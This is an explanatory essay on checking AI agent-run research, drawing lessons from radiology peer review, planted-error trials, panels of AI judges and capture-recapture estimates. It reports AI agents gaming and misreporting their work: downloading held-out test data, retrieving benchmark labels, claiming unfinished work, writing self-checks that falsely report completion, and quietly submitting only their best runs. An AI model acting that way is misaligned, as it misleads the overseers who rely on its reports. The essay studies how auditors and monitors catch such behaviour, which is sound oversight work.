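DiscoveryAgent works in rounds and saves every action and the state of its code. During one autonomous run, a separate AI agent that audits these records found that the model was using stored predictions, traced them to a download of the held-out test data, and identified the round in which the download happened. The researchers restored the state saved at the end of round 5, blocked the relevant web addresses, isolated the system's files more strictly, and reran the research from round 6. Further audits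 found no more access to the test data.

If the system had kept only the final code and the paper, the researchers might have had to discard the entire run, or might never have noticed the problem. A high score would not have been a reliable warning, because the clean rerun still came third among 113 methods. Another system, Kosmos, had a similar problem. Queen and colleagues had to exclude it from the same comparison because it had retrieved the benchmark's labels and scores from the internet.

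A simple search for leaks can produce many false alarms. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models build AI agents, uses a program that scans each run for words suggesting that the agent has seen something it shouldn't have. The program raised 348 alarms across seven tasks, and people who read them in context found no real leak. For example, it had flagged the phrase "ground truth" where agents used it for test cases they had made up. The designers deliberately made the program oversensitive, which is reasonable if missing a leak would be serious, but people still had to check all 348 alarms. By comparison, about one in three recalls in Dutch breast screening leads to a cancer diagnosis.

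### Papers that do not match the work

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding recent test of whole agent-run studies. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up must meet. The topics ranged from plasma physics to machine learning, and all the experiments could run on a computer. Nine agents each attempted every task, producing 135 papers with code and logs.

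An AI grader checked each paper for integrity, meaning whether it described the work truthfully, for example with numbers that matched the logs. The grader also checked whether the paper was complete, with the required files and records, and whether the research met the scientist's standard. Only 21 of the 135 papers passed every integrity criterion. One of those 21 was also complete, and none met the scientist's standard in full.

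In 90 papers the description did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed to have completed work that it had not done. In 23, the agent had used held-out data during development, so this problem persists in newer models.

The agents' own checks often did not detect missing work. For example, Claude Fable 5 left four of its planned experiments out of the program that launched the runs. It then wrote a second program to check that everything was finished, but gave it the first program's list, so it reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 submissions and found overly lenient self-checking of some kind in 58.

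The zero pass rate makes the papers look worse than they were, because one failed criterion was enough to fail a paper. GPT-6-Astra, the best of the nine agents, met 98% of the integrity criteria and 84% of the others. When Lee and colleagues required only 90% of the criteria in each group, the share of GPT-6-Astra's papers that met the scientist's standard rose from zero to 27%. Many failures were for missing or inadequate required files or records, which affected 128 of the 135 papers. These gaps make a result harder to check but not necessarily false.

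Grading was fast, taking about 28 minutes per paper, while an agent took about 14 hours on average to produce one. The accuracy of the grading is less certain because the grader, GPT-6-Astra, was also one of the nine agents and wrote 11 of the 21 papers that passed the integrity check. GPT-5.6-Sol, from the same company, wrote another six.

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, checked this by having a model from a different company regrade 30 of the papers using the same criteria. The second model ranked the companies' agents in the same order, which is some evidence against simple favouritism, though they caution that 30 papers are too few to isolate that effect. But it passed twice as many papers. The figure of 21 therefore depends heavily on the choice of grader, and a reviewer whose approvals were scored this way could be rated careless or competent depending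 on which grader was used.

In the same study, Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers back to the agents' files by hand. About four in five of the numbers without proper support did exist in the files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. For example, a paper might give an accuracy of 84% for its new method when that figure came from a run with other settings. The agents' work almost never failed the criteria meant to catch overt cheating, such as typing results directly into the code.

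A quick check that only searched the agent's files for each number in the paper accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers, because they appeared somewhere in those files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also compares the words around the number with the place where it was found. When the program certified a number, people agreed in 78 of 85 cases (92%). But it certified only about a quarter of the claims, and people found that most of the rest were also traceable. A pass was therefore much stronger evidence than a failure, as with attempts to reproduce a conference paper.

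### Sound engineering and rejected research

A paper can match its code, logs and data exactly and still be poor research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), agents worked on the central questions of two NeurIPS conference submissions that were not yet public. Each agent had six days and $3,000 for its language model, plus credits for running experiments. The people who wrote those submissions then reviewed the agents' papers as they would for a conference.

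The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents understood the questions and started with ideas close to those of the original authors, but dismissed them after testing them on small datasets, some of them artificial. They then presented the negative results as findings, although the tests were too weak to support them. Both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

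These papers would not have failed a proof check, a held-out test or a rerun. But AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the authors raised later, so part of this feedback was available within the six days. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings.

Results from two papers may not generalise far. The authors knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8, although a repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems. Models have improved quickly since. Opus 4.8 met 65% of the integrity criteria in *Into the Unknown*, and the later Opus 5.5 met 90%. But those criteria cover honest and accurate reporting, and the improvement may not carry over to deciding which experiment would answer a question.

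Agents can also overstate a result by reporting selectively. In Owen's InnovationEval (2026), as Alfaqeeh and colleagues summarise it, agents made many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best one for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although they were aware of it, according to their records. Little of the improvement remained without this selection. A reviewer who read only the write-up would have approved a gain that was mostly luck, and rerunning the winning code could have reproduced it.

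### How soon and how completely each claim can be checked

The table sorts research claims by how soon a reviewer could learn that they were wrong. The delays are rough estimates that assume someone decides to do the check.

| Claim | Delay | What the check settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| An explicit object, such as a circuit, has certain properties | Minutes | Almost everything | Whether the checking program measures the right property |
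| A theorem with a complete formal proof is true | Minutes to hours | Whether the formal statement is true | Whether it is the intended statement |
| A number comes from the experiment the paper names | Hours, with a full trace | Where the number came from | Whether the experiment was sound |
| The code gives the reported result | About as long as the first run | Whether the result comes out again | Leakage, selective reporting and choice of metric or benchmark |
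| A method beats another on a given kind of data | Hours to weeks, with new test data | Whether the advantage is real on that data | Whether it holds on other data or larger models |
| A study answers its research question | Days of an expert's time | What that expert thinks | Whether other experts, or later results, agree |
| A method works on much larger models | Months to years | Whether it works at the sizes tested | Whether it works at sizes nobody has tried |
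| A method will work on future models | Until those models exist | Nothing before then | Everything before then |

A single agent-run study usually contains claims from several rows. Suppose an agent reports that a new optimiser trains language models 1.4 times as fast as the standard one, and recommends it for the company's next large model. A reviewer can check within a day whether the 1.4 figure came from the right run and whether it can be reproduced. Checking whether the agent tuned the standard optimiser as carefully as the new one could take a week, because the reviewer has to read the trace and perhaps run more experiments. The company can find out whether the speed-up holds for the large model only by training it, and perhaps only by also training a second one with the standard optimiser.

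## Second readers and agreement in place of ground truth

When a computer can't check a claim, a second reviewer can read the study and give an opinion within days. Radiologists also rely on second opinions, especially for scans that will never lead to a biopsy. A second reader can review a normal-looking scan as easily as a suspicious one, and can review a study that nobody will ever replicate, so second readings can cover far more cases than most other kinds of feedback. Their weakness is accuracy, because the second reader may be the one who is wrong.

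### Discrepancy audits

In a discrepancy audit, a second radiologist looks at some of a department's scans, and the department counts the cases on which the two readers disagree. The American College of Radiology (ACR) launched the widely used RADPEER scheme for this in 2002. According to ACR's *RADPEER*, radiologists do the reviews during their ordinary work. A radiologist who reads a new scan often looks at the patient's earlier ones, forms an opinion of the earlier report, and submits a score for it. This takes little extra time, but it leaves out patients who never have another scan. The second reading is also not blind, because the reviewer can see the newer images and usually the colleague's report.

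A score of 1 means the reviewer agrees with the report. A score of 2 means an understandable miss, and a 3 means an error on something a radiologist should get right most of the time. The reviewer can add an "a" if the discrepancy is unlikely to matter to the patient or a "b" if it is likely to. *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies* (Vijayakumar, Rama Krishnan et al., 2024) gives a subtle liver mass as an example of 2b and a missed appendicitis as one of 3b.

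Their own audit covered 1,250 CT scans from a hospital in Pondicherry, India. Trainees on call wrote the first reports, and consultants issued the final ones within 24 hours. The two differed in 14% of cases, and in 6% the difference could have significantly changed the diagnosis or treatment. The discrepancy rate was 18% for first-year trainees and 7% for third-year trainees. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* gives similar figures for 993 CT and MRI examinations, with discrepancies in 14.5% and a change to the patient's care in 5.6%.

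Rates in everyday practice are lower. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, estimates them at 3–5%. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* cites rates of 2.9% to 4.4% from studies using RADPEER. Its pilot found 0.7%, partly because it included no CT or MRI scans. The highest rates come from blind rereading. Bruno (2017), in *256 Shades of gray*, describes a 2010 study at Massachusetts General Hospital in which leading specialists reread abdominal and pelvic CT scans without knowing what had happened to the patients. They disagreed with one another on more than 30% of the scans, and with their own earlier readings on more than 25%.

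An audit can give radiologists a lot of feedback. *Peer Learning and Operationalizing During COVID-19 Pandemic and Beyond* (Virarkar, Morani and colleagues, 2021) describes a Houston department where the reporting software prompts a review of a randomly chosen earlier case after every 20th report. At that rate, colleagues would check about 900 of the roughly 18,000 cases that Bruno estimates a typical American radiologist reads each year. By comparison, a breast screening radiologist may learn of about two arguable misses a year from interval cancers.

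### Why scored reviews under-report errors

In a survey of RADPEER users covered by Radiology Business, 31% said that significant discrepancies were under-reported at their practice, and 44% said they were not. The reasons for under-reporting included fear of lawsuits and retribution, too little anonymity, and reluctance to spend time on the paperwork. Hospitals can also use the scores in deciding whether a doctor may keep practising there, so a reviewer who gives a poor score of 3 may be putting a colleague's job at risk. *Optimizing Professional Practice Evaluation to Enable a Nonpunitive Learning Health System Approach* (Sandborg, Hartman and colleagues, 2020) states that scored review in radiology very rarely identified a poorly performing radiologist, although this was one of its purposes.

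External reviewers have less reason to be lenient than colleagues do. *Image Interpretation Discrepancy Rates Measured by External Peer Review* (2013) reports significant errors in 3–4% of examinations, up to ten times the rates from internal RADPEER reviews. The figures come from the American Medical Foundation, which carries out external reviews and so has an interest in the comparison. The tenfold difference also applies only to practices with very low internal rates. Other RADPEER studies found about as many discrepancies as the foundation did, though their counts included minor ones.

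Honest reviewers also differ in how they score. In *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings*, 21 specialists scored the same discrepancies. Their kappa was 0.11, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In 20 cases, they didn't even agree on whether there was a discrepancy. A radiologist's score may therefore depend heavily on who did the review.

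### Peer learning and the missing error rate

Many radiology departments have responded by replacing scores with peer learning, in which radiologists discuss instructive cases to improve the whole group's work. The hospital deals with concerns about an individual's competence separately. According to Sandborg and colleagues, the main steps in the change are to collect cases that someone thinks are worth learning from, instead of drawing them at random, and to replace numerical scores with descriptions of what could be learned. They add that radiologists report more errors under this system and find it more useful.

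Most of the 547 radiologists who answered a survey reported in Health Imaging's *Most radiologists have moved toward peer learning, but many want more standardization* said their workplace now used peer learning. But the researchers had written to more than 17,000 people, and those with strong opinions about peer review may have been the most likely to answer.

A peer learning collection can teach radiologists a lot but can't show how often they are wrong. Koo and Smith (2019), in *Does learning from mistakes have to be painful*, analysed 632 cases from 30 teaching meetings at a large hospital trust in Leeds. They found recurring mistakes, including 58 missed lung cancers, and used them to plan training. But they call the cases a selective, biased sample of the department's discrepancies. Melanoma was over-represented, for example, because the chair of the meetings specialised in it. Nobody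 knows how many other reports colleagues checked and found correct, or how many mistakes they noticed but never submitted.

The number of submitted cases can't show whether a department is improving either. In Leeds, the share of consultants who submitted at least one case a year rose from 45% in 2012 to 72% in 2016. A department can receive more cases even as it makes fewer errors if its staff become more willing to discuss mistakes.

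A department can use case review for both teaching and measurement if it keeps randomly selected cases separate from volunteered ones. The Houston department discusses 20 to 25 cases at each monthly meeting. Members vote on whether each one was correct, a "great call" or a learning opportunity, and the radiologist who read the scan learns the result. Some of these cases come from the random prompts and others from volunteers. The random ones could yield a discrepancy rate if the department counted them separately. ACR has announced RADPEER QI, a successor to RADPEER that combines review with peer learning.

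For a company that reviews agent-run experiments, a collection of its most instructive failures would be good training material, but the company would need a random sample of approved studies to estimate how often its reviewers are wrong.

### Whose mistake is it?

Even a random sample with honest scores shows how often readers disagree, not how often they are wrong. Vijayakumar and colleagues treated the consultant's report as the truth, as audits of trainees usually do, and acknowledge that this may have biased their results. Consultants are probably right more often than first-year trainees, but when two equally good readers disagree, a department that always blames the first reader will be wrong about half the time.

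Suppose the first reader is wrong on 170 of 1,000 scans, and a second reader is also wrong 17% of the time, independently of the first. The second will misread about 141 of the 830 scans that the first read correctly, and will correctly read about 141 of the 170 that the first misread. The two will disagree on at least 282 scans, so an audit that counts every disagreement as the first reader's error will give an error rate of 28% instead of 17%.

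In *Improving the Reliability of Peer Review Without a Gold Standard*, Äijö, Elgort and colleagues (2024) tested how far this problem distorts an audit and whether statistics can correct it. They simulated 100 radiologists who graded an abnormality as 0, 1 or 2, which for a knee ligament could mean normal, partly torn or completely torn. Each radiologist had a true error rate of 17%, and the simulated reviewers had error rates of 13%, 17% or 22%. Each method in the table was allotted 9,000 reviews.

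| Method | Scans checked | Median difference from the true rate, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One second reader | 90 per radiologist | +9.4 | 0.7 to 18.8 |
| Majority of three readers | 30 per radiologist | +2.9 | −10.6 to 20.1 |
| Bayesian method | 300 by three readers, then 81 per radiologist by one | −0.6 | −5.6 to 4.8 |
| Perfect second reader | 90 per radiologist | 0.0 | −6.9 to 8.1 |

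The typical radiologist appeared to be wrong 26.4% of the time when judged against a single second reader. The majority opinion of three readers gave a more accurate error rate, but it was still too high because two of the three sometimes make the same mistake. Tripling the number of reviews made the estimates less variable but did not remove this bias.

### The Bayesian method

The Bayesian method works without the true grade of any scan. In its first step, three readers grade each of 300 randomly chosen scans. The pattern of agreement among readers shows how often they confuse one grade with another. Bayes' theorem then gives a matrix of the probabilities that each reader is right for every combination of grades.

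One row of the matrix covers scans that the first reader graded 0 and the second graded 1. The true grade for these scans has a 60% chance of being 1, a 34% chance of being 0, and a 6% chance of being 2, so the first reader has a 66% chance of being wrong.

In the second step, one reviewer checks each of the remaining scans, and the method uses the matrix to convert each result into a probability of error. A disagreement like the one above adds 0.66 to the first reader's count of errors, whereas an ordinary audit would add 1. The estimated error rate is the sum of these probabilities divided by the number of scans.

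The method also worked when the reviewers were less accurate than the people they reviewed. When every reviewer was wrong 22% of the time, it overstated the true rate by 1.2 points, compared with 15.1 points for a single second reader. About 100 scans with three readings were enough to remove nearly all the bias.

These results come from simulated data, though Äijö and colleagues based the error rates on 33,989 real examinations. The lead author, Tarmo Äijö, worked for Covera Health, a company that assesses radiology quality. The results could still be right, but the method needs to be tested on real scans where the truth is known.

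The simulation also gave all 100 radiologists the same true error rate, which probably makes the method look more accurate than it is. The matrix describes an average radiologist, so it pulls each radiologist's estimated error rate towards the average. In a simplified version with yes-or-no answers and an average error rate of 17%, a radiologist who is wrong 34% of the time would be estimated at about 22%. The method may therefore be better at measuring a whole group than at identifying its least accurate member.

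### Using the method on research reviews

A company could use the same two steps for agent-run experiments. Three reviewers would separately judge each of 100 or more studies, choosing from a fixed set of verdicts, such as "the conclusion holds", "the conclusion is too strong" and "the conclusion is wrong". Then a single second reviewer would check a random sample of each person's approvals. The company would have an estimate of its error rate within weeks, without waiting for replications.

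If a careful review takes a day, the first step would take 300 working days for 100 studies with three reviews each. Äijö and colleagues also say that a hospital must estimate the matrix separately for each kind of abnormality and start again if its reviewers change significantly. A company might similarly need one matrix for data leakage and another for overstated conclusions. If AI models did some of the reviewing, the company would need new matrices whenever it replaced a model, because AI reviewers can differ as much as the two models that graded the same papers for Alfaqeeh and colleagues.

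A larger problem is that the calculation depends on readers making their mistakes independently. Suppose two equally good readers answer a yes-or-no question and agree on 72% of cases. If their errors are independent, each must be right about 83% of the time, since two such readers would both be right on 69% of cases and both wrong on 3%. Now suppose each is still wrong 17% of the time, but they tend to be wrong about the same cases, with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors. They would agree on 86% of cases, and the same calculation would put their error rate below 8%, because agreement alone doesn't distinguish shared mistakes from shared correct answers.

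Correlation also reduces the value of a second reviewer as a safeguard. If each of two reviewers misses a share m of errors, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

If two reviewers each miss 30% of errors and their misses are independent, both will miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of errors. With a correlation of 0.5, the share rises to 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 19.5%. That is more than twice as many, but still fewer than the 30% that one reviewer would miss alone.

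Some correlation between readers' errors is almost inevitable. Bruno cites research showing that a radiologist's mistake tended to recur in later examinations of the same patient, even when someone else read them. The finding may have been hard for anyone to see, or the later reader may have relied on the earlier report. Research reviewers can share blind spots for similar reasons. They may have learned the same methods from the same colleagues, and an agent's write-up that persuades one may well persuade the other. If the agent leaves its failed runs out of the trace, no reviewer who relies on the trace can find them.

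### Panels of AI judges

AI agents produce so many results that other agents will probably do much of the second reading. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) had groups of agents work for a few weeks on problems in optimisation and physical science, with a fresh agent reviewing every result. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that reviewing everything themselves would take months. A fresh agent that runs on the same model may repeat the first one's mistakes.

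Using several models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

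k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. For this panel, that is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and that answer was wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a unanimous answer would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Models from different developers shared almost as many errors as models from the same one. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more correlated.

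Kohli also tried the 1979 Dawid–Skene method, which, like the Bayesian method for radiologists, estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement alone. It was right on 70.7% of pairs, slightly fewer than a majority vote. It did a little better than the majority on one of the other three tasks, but never came close to the accuracy nine independent judges should achieve. A company that used a panel of models for the first step of the Bayesian method could therefore get a badly misleading matrix.

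Some of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so the annotators' most common answer may not be the only reasonable one. This ambiguity probably doesn't explain the result, because the panel was also worth about two votes on a task with definite answers, choosing the better of two responses to a prompt. But none of the tasks involved reviewing research, and Kohli notes that the correlation could differ for something like code review.

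More accurate models don't seem to have more independent errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested three strong models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on 400 pairs of responses. The models were right about 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as only 1.4 independent votes. They all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. Adjusting for how difficult weaker models found each case made almost no difference, which suggests that the strong models don't fail together just because some cases are hard.

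Weaker models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the strong models. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to a panel of six strong ones, the panel went from being worth 1.9 independent votes to 3.8. But the larger panel was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three strongest models alone. A company might therefore do better to recheck a study when a weaker model objects than to give that model an equal vote.

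A panel can also be unreliable when the measured correlation among its votes is low. Hossain and colleagues changed some of the correct answers so that a group of models with a similar bias would be wrong together. The correlation among the models' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the panel look more independent, but its majority decisions became less reliable. They recommend checking any panel against a small set of cases with trusted answers. The methods they tested needed about 100 such cases.

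### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Two reviewers can also use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many errors they both missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark and release one catch of fish, then check what share of a second catch is marked. If half are marked, the first catch probably contained about half of the fish in the lake.

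Suppose that two reviewers separately read the same set of agent-run experiments. One finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 12 errors, which suggests a sensitivity of 50%. If the 10 errors that the second reviewer found are half of the total, there are 20 in all:

12 × 10 / 6 = 20

The reviewers found 16 different errors between them (12 + 10 − 6), so about four of the estimated 20 remain. The first reviewer's estimated sensitivity is 12 / 20, or 60%. The company can estimate how many errors each reviewer missed without knowing the truth about any study that they both approved.

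The estimate is rough when the numbers are this small. If the reviewers had found five errors in common, the estimate would be 24, and with seven it would be about 17. It also assumes that every reported error is real. If each reviewer had also raised two false alarms that the other did not, the estimate would be 14 × 12 / 6 = 28.

Shared blind spots push the estimate in the other direction. Suppose the experiments contain another 10 errors that neither reviewer could have noticed, perhaps because both trusted the same faulty benchmark. The true total is then 30, and the first reviewer's sensitivity is 40%, not 60%. But the reviewers still find 12 and 10 errors, with 6 in common, so the estimated total is still 20. If their misses had been independent, reviewers with these sensitivities would have found about four of the same errors, and the calculation would have given 30.

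The estimate can instead be too high if the reviewers have different specialties. If one mainly checks code and the other mainly checks statistics, they will find few of the same errors, even if together they find nearly all of them. With two people of similar training, or two similar AI models, the estimate is more likely to be too low. A company can't tell from the overlap alone how far off the estimate is, but it could find out by giving both reviewers studies with errors it already knows about.

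## Planted errors and test sets

A company that plants errors in some of the studies it gives its reviewers can score every verdict on those studies, including approvals, the same day, instead of waiting for a replication that may never happen. However, reviewers may not judge these studies as they judge their ordinary work, and the planted errors may not resemble the ones that agents make. Radiologists have used a version of this method for more than 30 years, so there is some evidence on how much these weaknesses matter.

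### Test scores and later practice

A radiology test set is a collection of old scans with proven diagnoses. Britain's PERFORMS scheme introduced the idea to breast screening in 1991, and Australia's BREAST programme later added digital images and automatic feedback. *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* (Qenam, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical set as 60 cases, about 20 of them with cancer. Readers mark whatever looks suspicious, and the software shows them their score and mistakes as soon as they finish.

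The researchers compared the test scores of 41 readers in New South Wales with their cancer detection rates in real screening, in the two years before and the two years after the year of their first test. The median rate rose from 5.5 to 6.2 cancers per 1,000 women, a change that could be due to chance. Individual rates rose for 28 readers and fell for 13. Readers with higher sensitivity on the test tended to improve more, with a correlation of 0.69.

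However, the test probably did not pick out the most skilled readers. The readers who later improved had a median specificity of 66.5% on the test, against 83% for the others, so they also raised more false alarms. A combined measure of how well each reader separated cancers from healthy cases had almost no correlation with later improvement (0.07). Readers who are quick to suspect cancer usually find more cancers, both on a test and in a clinic, and this may explain most of what the sensitivity score predicted.

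The scores didn't match the readers' past performance either. The readers who improved after the test went from finding 5.3 cancers per 1,000 women to 6.2, while the others fell from 6.2 to 5.5. Ranking readers by test sensitivity would therefore have tended to put those with the weaker recent record on top.

Part of this swap is probably chance. The median reader read about 3,800 mammograms a year and would find roughly 42 cancers in two years. That number would typically vary by six or seven through chance, or about 0.9 per 1,000 women. Chance would not make the changes correlate with the test scores, but without a comparison group the study can't show that taking the test caused the changes.

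Test sets have also shaped the standards for whole screening programmes. According to Geertse and colleagues, the Dutch screening targets were based mainly on a 2005 laboratory study that used test sets of film mammograms. Recall rates rose considerably after the switch to digital images, and in 2010 all 12 groups of radiologists exceeded the recall limit for women attending for the first time. When the programme raised that limit in 2016, it also raised the detection target for these women from 5.5 to 7 cancers per 1,000.

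The revision doesn't prove that the test sets had been misleading, because the technology had also changed. Most groups still recalled too many first-time attenders under the new limit, and Geertse and colleagues think the targets may be unrealistic. They want new targets based on digital mammograms in everyday screening, and a Dutch study with that purpose began in 2019.

### Rare cancers and the knowledge of being tested

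About a third of the cases in a BREAST test set have cancer. In North American screening, three or four women in every 1,000 have it, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. In laboratory experiments, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even with unlimited time to look at each image. They seem to stop searching sooner and to require stronger evidence before they report anything.

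Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether this happens to radiologists at work. Over nine months, they added 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to routine screening at a Boston hospital. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part but did not know which cases were planted, and none reported recognising one. The planted cases raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. Nine months after the last planted case, six of the radiologists read all 100 in one session of about three hours, knowing it was an experiment.

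The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%) in ordinary work and 12% of the same cancers in the test session. In the test, each of those 15 cancers was found by at least one of the six radiologists, and seven were found by all six, so the missed cancers were visible to someone looking under different conditions. False alarms rose from 20% of the healthy cases in ordinary work to 27% in the test, although that difference could be due to chance.

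A hospital that relied on the test would have estimated its radiologists' sensitivity at 88%, when in practice it was closer to 70%. The size of the gap is uncertain because only one radiologist read each planted case in the clinic. The cause is also uncertain, because cancer was more common in the test session than in ordinary work and the radiologists knew they were being tested. Evans and colleagues argue that the rarity of cancer in the clinic is the more likely explanation, because radiologists should try harder when they believe a patient's health depends on it, and because the pattern of errors matches the laboratory experiments. The cause matters less than the result for anyone designing a test, because an announced test with many flawed cases differs from ordinary work in both ways.

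The same problem affects calibration. Suppose a warning sign is nine times as common in flawed studies as in sound ones. In a test set where half the studies are flawed, a reviewer who sees the sign should be 90% confident that the study is flawed. In ordinary work where one study in 20 is flawed, the odds are 9 × (5/95), or about 0.47 to 1, and the right confidence is 32%. A reviewer who learned to say 90% on the test set, like the trainees who practised on knee scans half of which showed a torn ligament, would be badly overconfident in ordinary work.

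Rarity is probably less of a problem for reviewers of agent-run research currently, because flaws in agents' papers are still common. If agents improve, serious flaws will become rarer, and reviewers may miss a larger share of them.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports experiments that added fake targets to a simulated screening task so that targets would no longer seem rare. Participants found more of the real targets, but in the second experiment their false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and they became no better at telling targets from harmless images. That rate would be far too high for a screening programme, but it might be acceptable for research reviewers if a false alarm required only an hour of extra checking.

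### Errors planted in journal manuscripts

Medical journals have also planted errors to test peer review. In a 1998 trial by William Baxt and colleagues, 203 reviewers for an emergency medicine journal read a fictitious manuscript and found about a third of its ten major errors. According to *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*, 68% did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions. *The Peer Review Process* describes another trial from the same year, in which Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper and no reviewer found more than five.

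The largest trial took place at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, randomly assigned 607 of the journal's reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught course or no training. Each reviewer received the same three papers during the study, each with nine major and five minor planted errors. Between 418 and 522 reviewers took part for each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*.

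Before training, the reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, or 29%. Across all three groups, the average was 2.71 on the second paper and 3.0 on the third. The trained groups found significantly more major errors than the untrained group at first, but ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes changes in scientific publishing, notes that the benefit was no longer apparent six months later. Training also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection, so part of the early gain may have come from a more critical attitude. A Cochrane review of ten studies concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

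These averages may make the reviewers look worse than they were, because a reviewer who finds two fatal flaws may stop reading and recommend rejection, which is a correct verdict for the journal. But in the *BMJ* trial, reviewers who did not reject a paper had found fewer errors than those who did. More than 60% of those who rejected a paper had noticed that its method of assigning patients to treatments was biased, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

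A paper with nine major errors is much easier to reject than a paper with one. A reviewer with a 29% chance of finding each error, independently of the rest, would find at least one of the nine 95% of the time, but would miss a single error 71% of the time. Verdicts on heavily altered papers therefore can't show how reviewers would treat a study that is sound apart from one serious flaw. A company should normally plant one error per study.

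Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that review by agents should be compared with human review as it actually works, and these trials suggest that standard is low. But journal reviewers usually see only the paper, and some flaws can't be detected from the paper alone. A company's reviewers could also have the code and the trace, along with AI tools to search both.

### The DiscoveryAgent experiments

Queen and colleagues ran two experiments on how much the trace helps, using the records that their research system, DiscoveryAgent, keeps for its AI auditors.

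In the first experiment, the auditors worked alone. The researchers took 50 claims from a report that DiscoveryAgent had written about classifying stars of varying brightness, and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. Some alterations changed a number or a sample size, while others removed a caveat or described a validation step that had never happened. The auditor labeled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain, and only "misrepresented" counted as a detection. The researchers repeated this with five different selections of 25 claims. They used GPT-5.6 models as auditors because Claude models had inserted the errors.

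They scored the auditors with a measure called F1, which combines sensitivity (S) with precision (P), the share of flagged claims that really were altered. Precision is the equivalent of PPV in screening. The formula is

F1 = 2 × P × S / (P + S)

F1 is 1 if the auditor flags every altered claim and nothing else, and it is low if either precision (P) or sensitivity (S) is low. For example, an auditor that flagged 24 of the 25 altered claims and one sound claim would have a precision, sensitivity and F1 of 0.96.

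With the trace, the strongest auditor had an average F1 of 0.965. With only the report, its F1 fell to 0.268, probably because the auditor seldom had enough evidence to call a claim misrepresented. The low score doesn't mean that the auditor chose worse than at random. An auditor that correctly flagged four of the 25 altered claims and nothing else would score about the same (0.276), while one that flagged all 50 claims would score 0.667, with perfect sensitivity and a precision of 0.5.

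How a trace is organised also affects how well auditors find errors. When the researchers repeated the experiment with two other research systems, auditors did worse with those systems' records, although the evidence was usually there. One altered report gave the share of data available in a certain colour band as 58.7% instead of 44.3%, and only three of six audits caught the error, because the summary pointed to a separate file for the true value. Another altered report left out a warning that the same data had been used both to choose the model and to evaluate it. All three audits missed this because the evidence was scattered across several experiments.

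Half the claims in this test were false, which makes an auditor's warnings look more reliable than they would be in ordinary use. If the best auditor's precision and sensitivity were both 0.965, it flagged 3.5% of the sound claims. Given 1,000 claims, 20 of them false, it would flag about 19 of the false claims and 34 of the sound ones, so only 36% of its warnings would be right.

For the second experiment, which tested people, Queen and colleagues had an AI auditor write a paper about one of DiscoveryAgent's protein studies, and language models proposed 75 errors to insert. The researchers removed the easy ones, the duplicates and those that would be almost impossible to find in the time allowed, which left 36. They randomly divided eight people into two groups of four and gave each person an hour to review the paper. One group had the paper and the code, and could search the code for keywords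 but not use AI. The other group also had the trace and an AI auditor that could answer questions about it.

| | Paper and code | Paper, code, trace and AI auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 4 | 4 |
| Problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.5 |
| Reports that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

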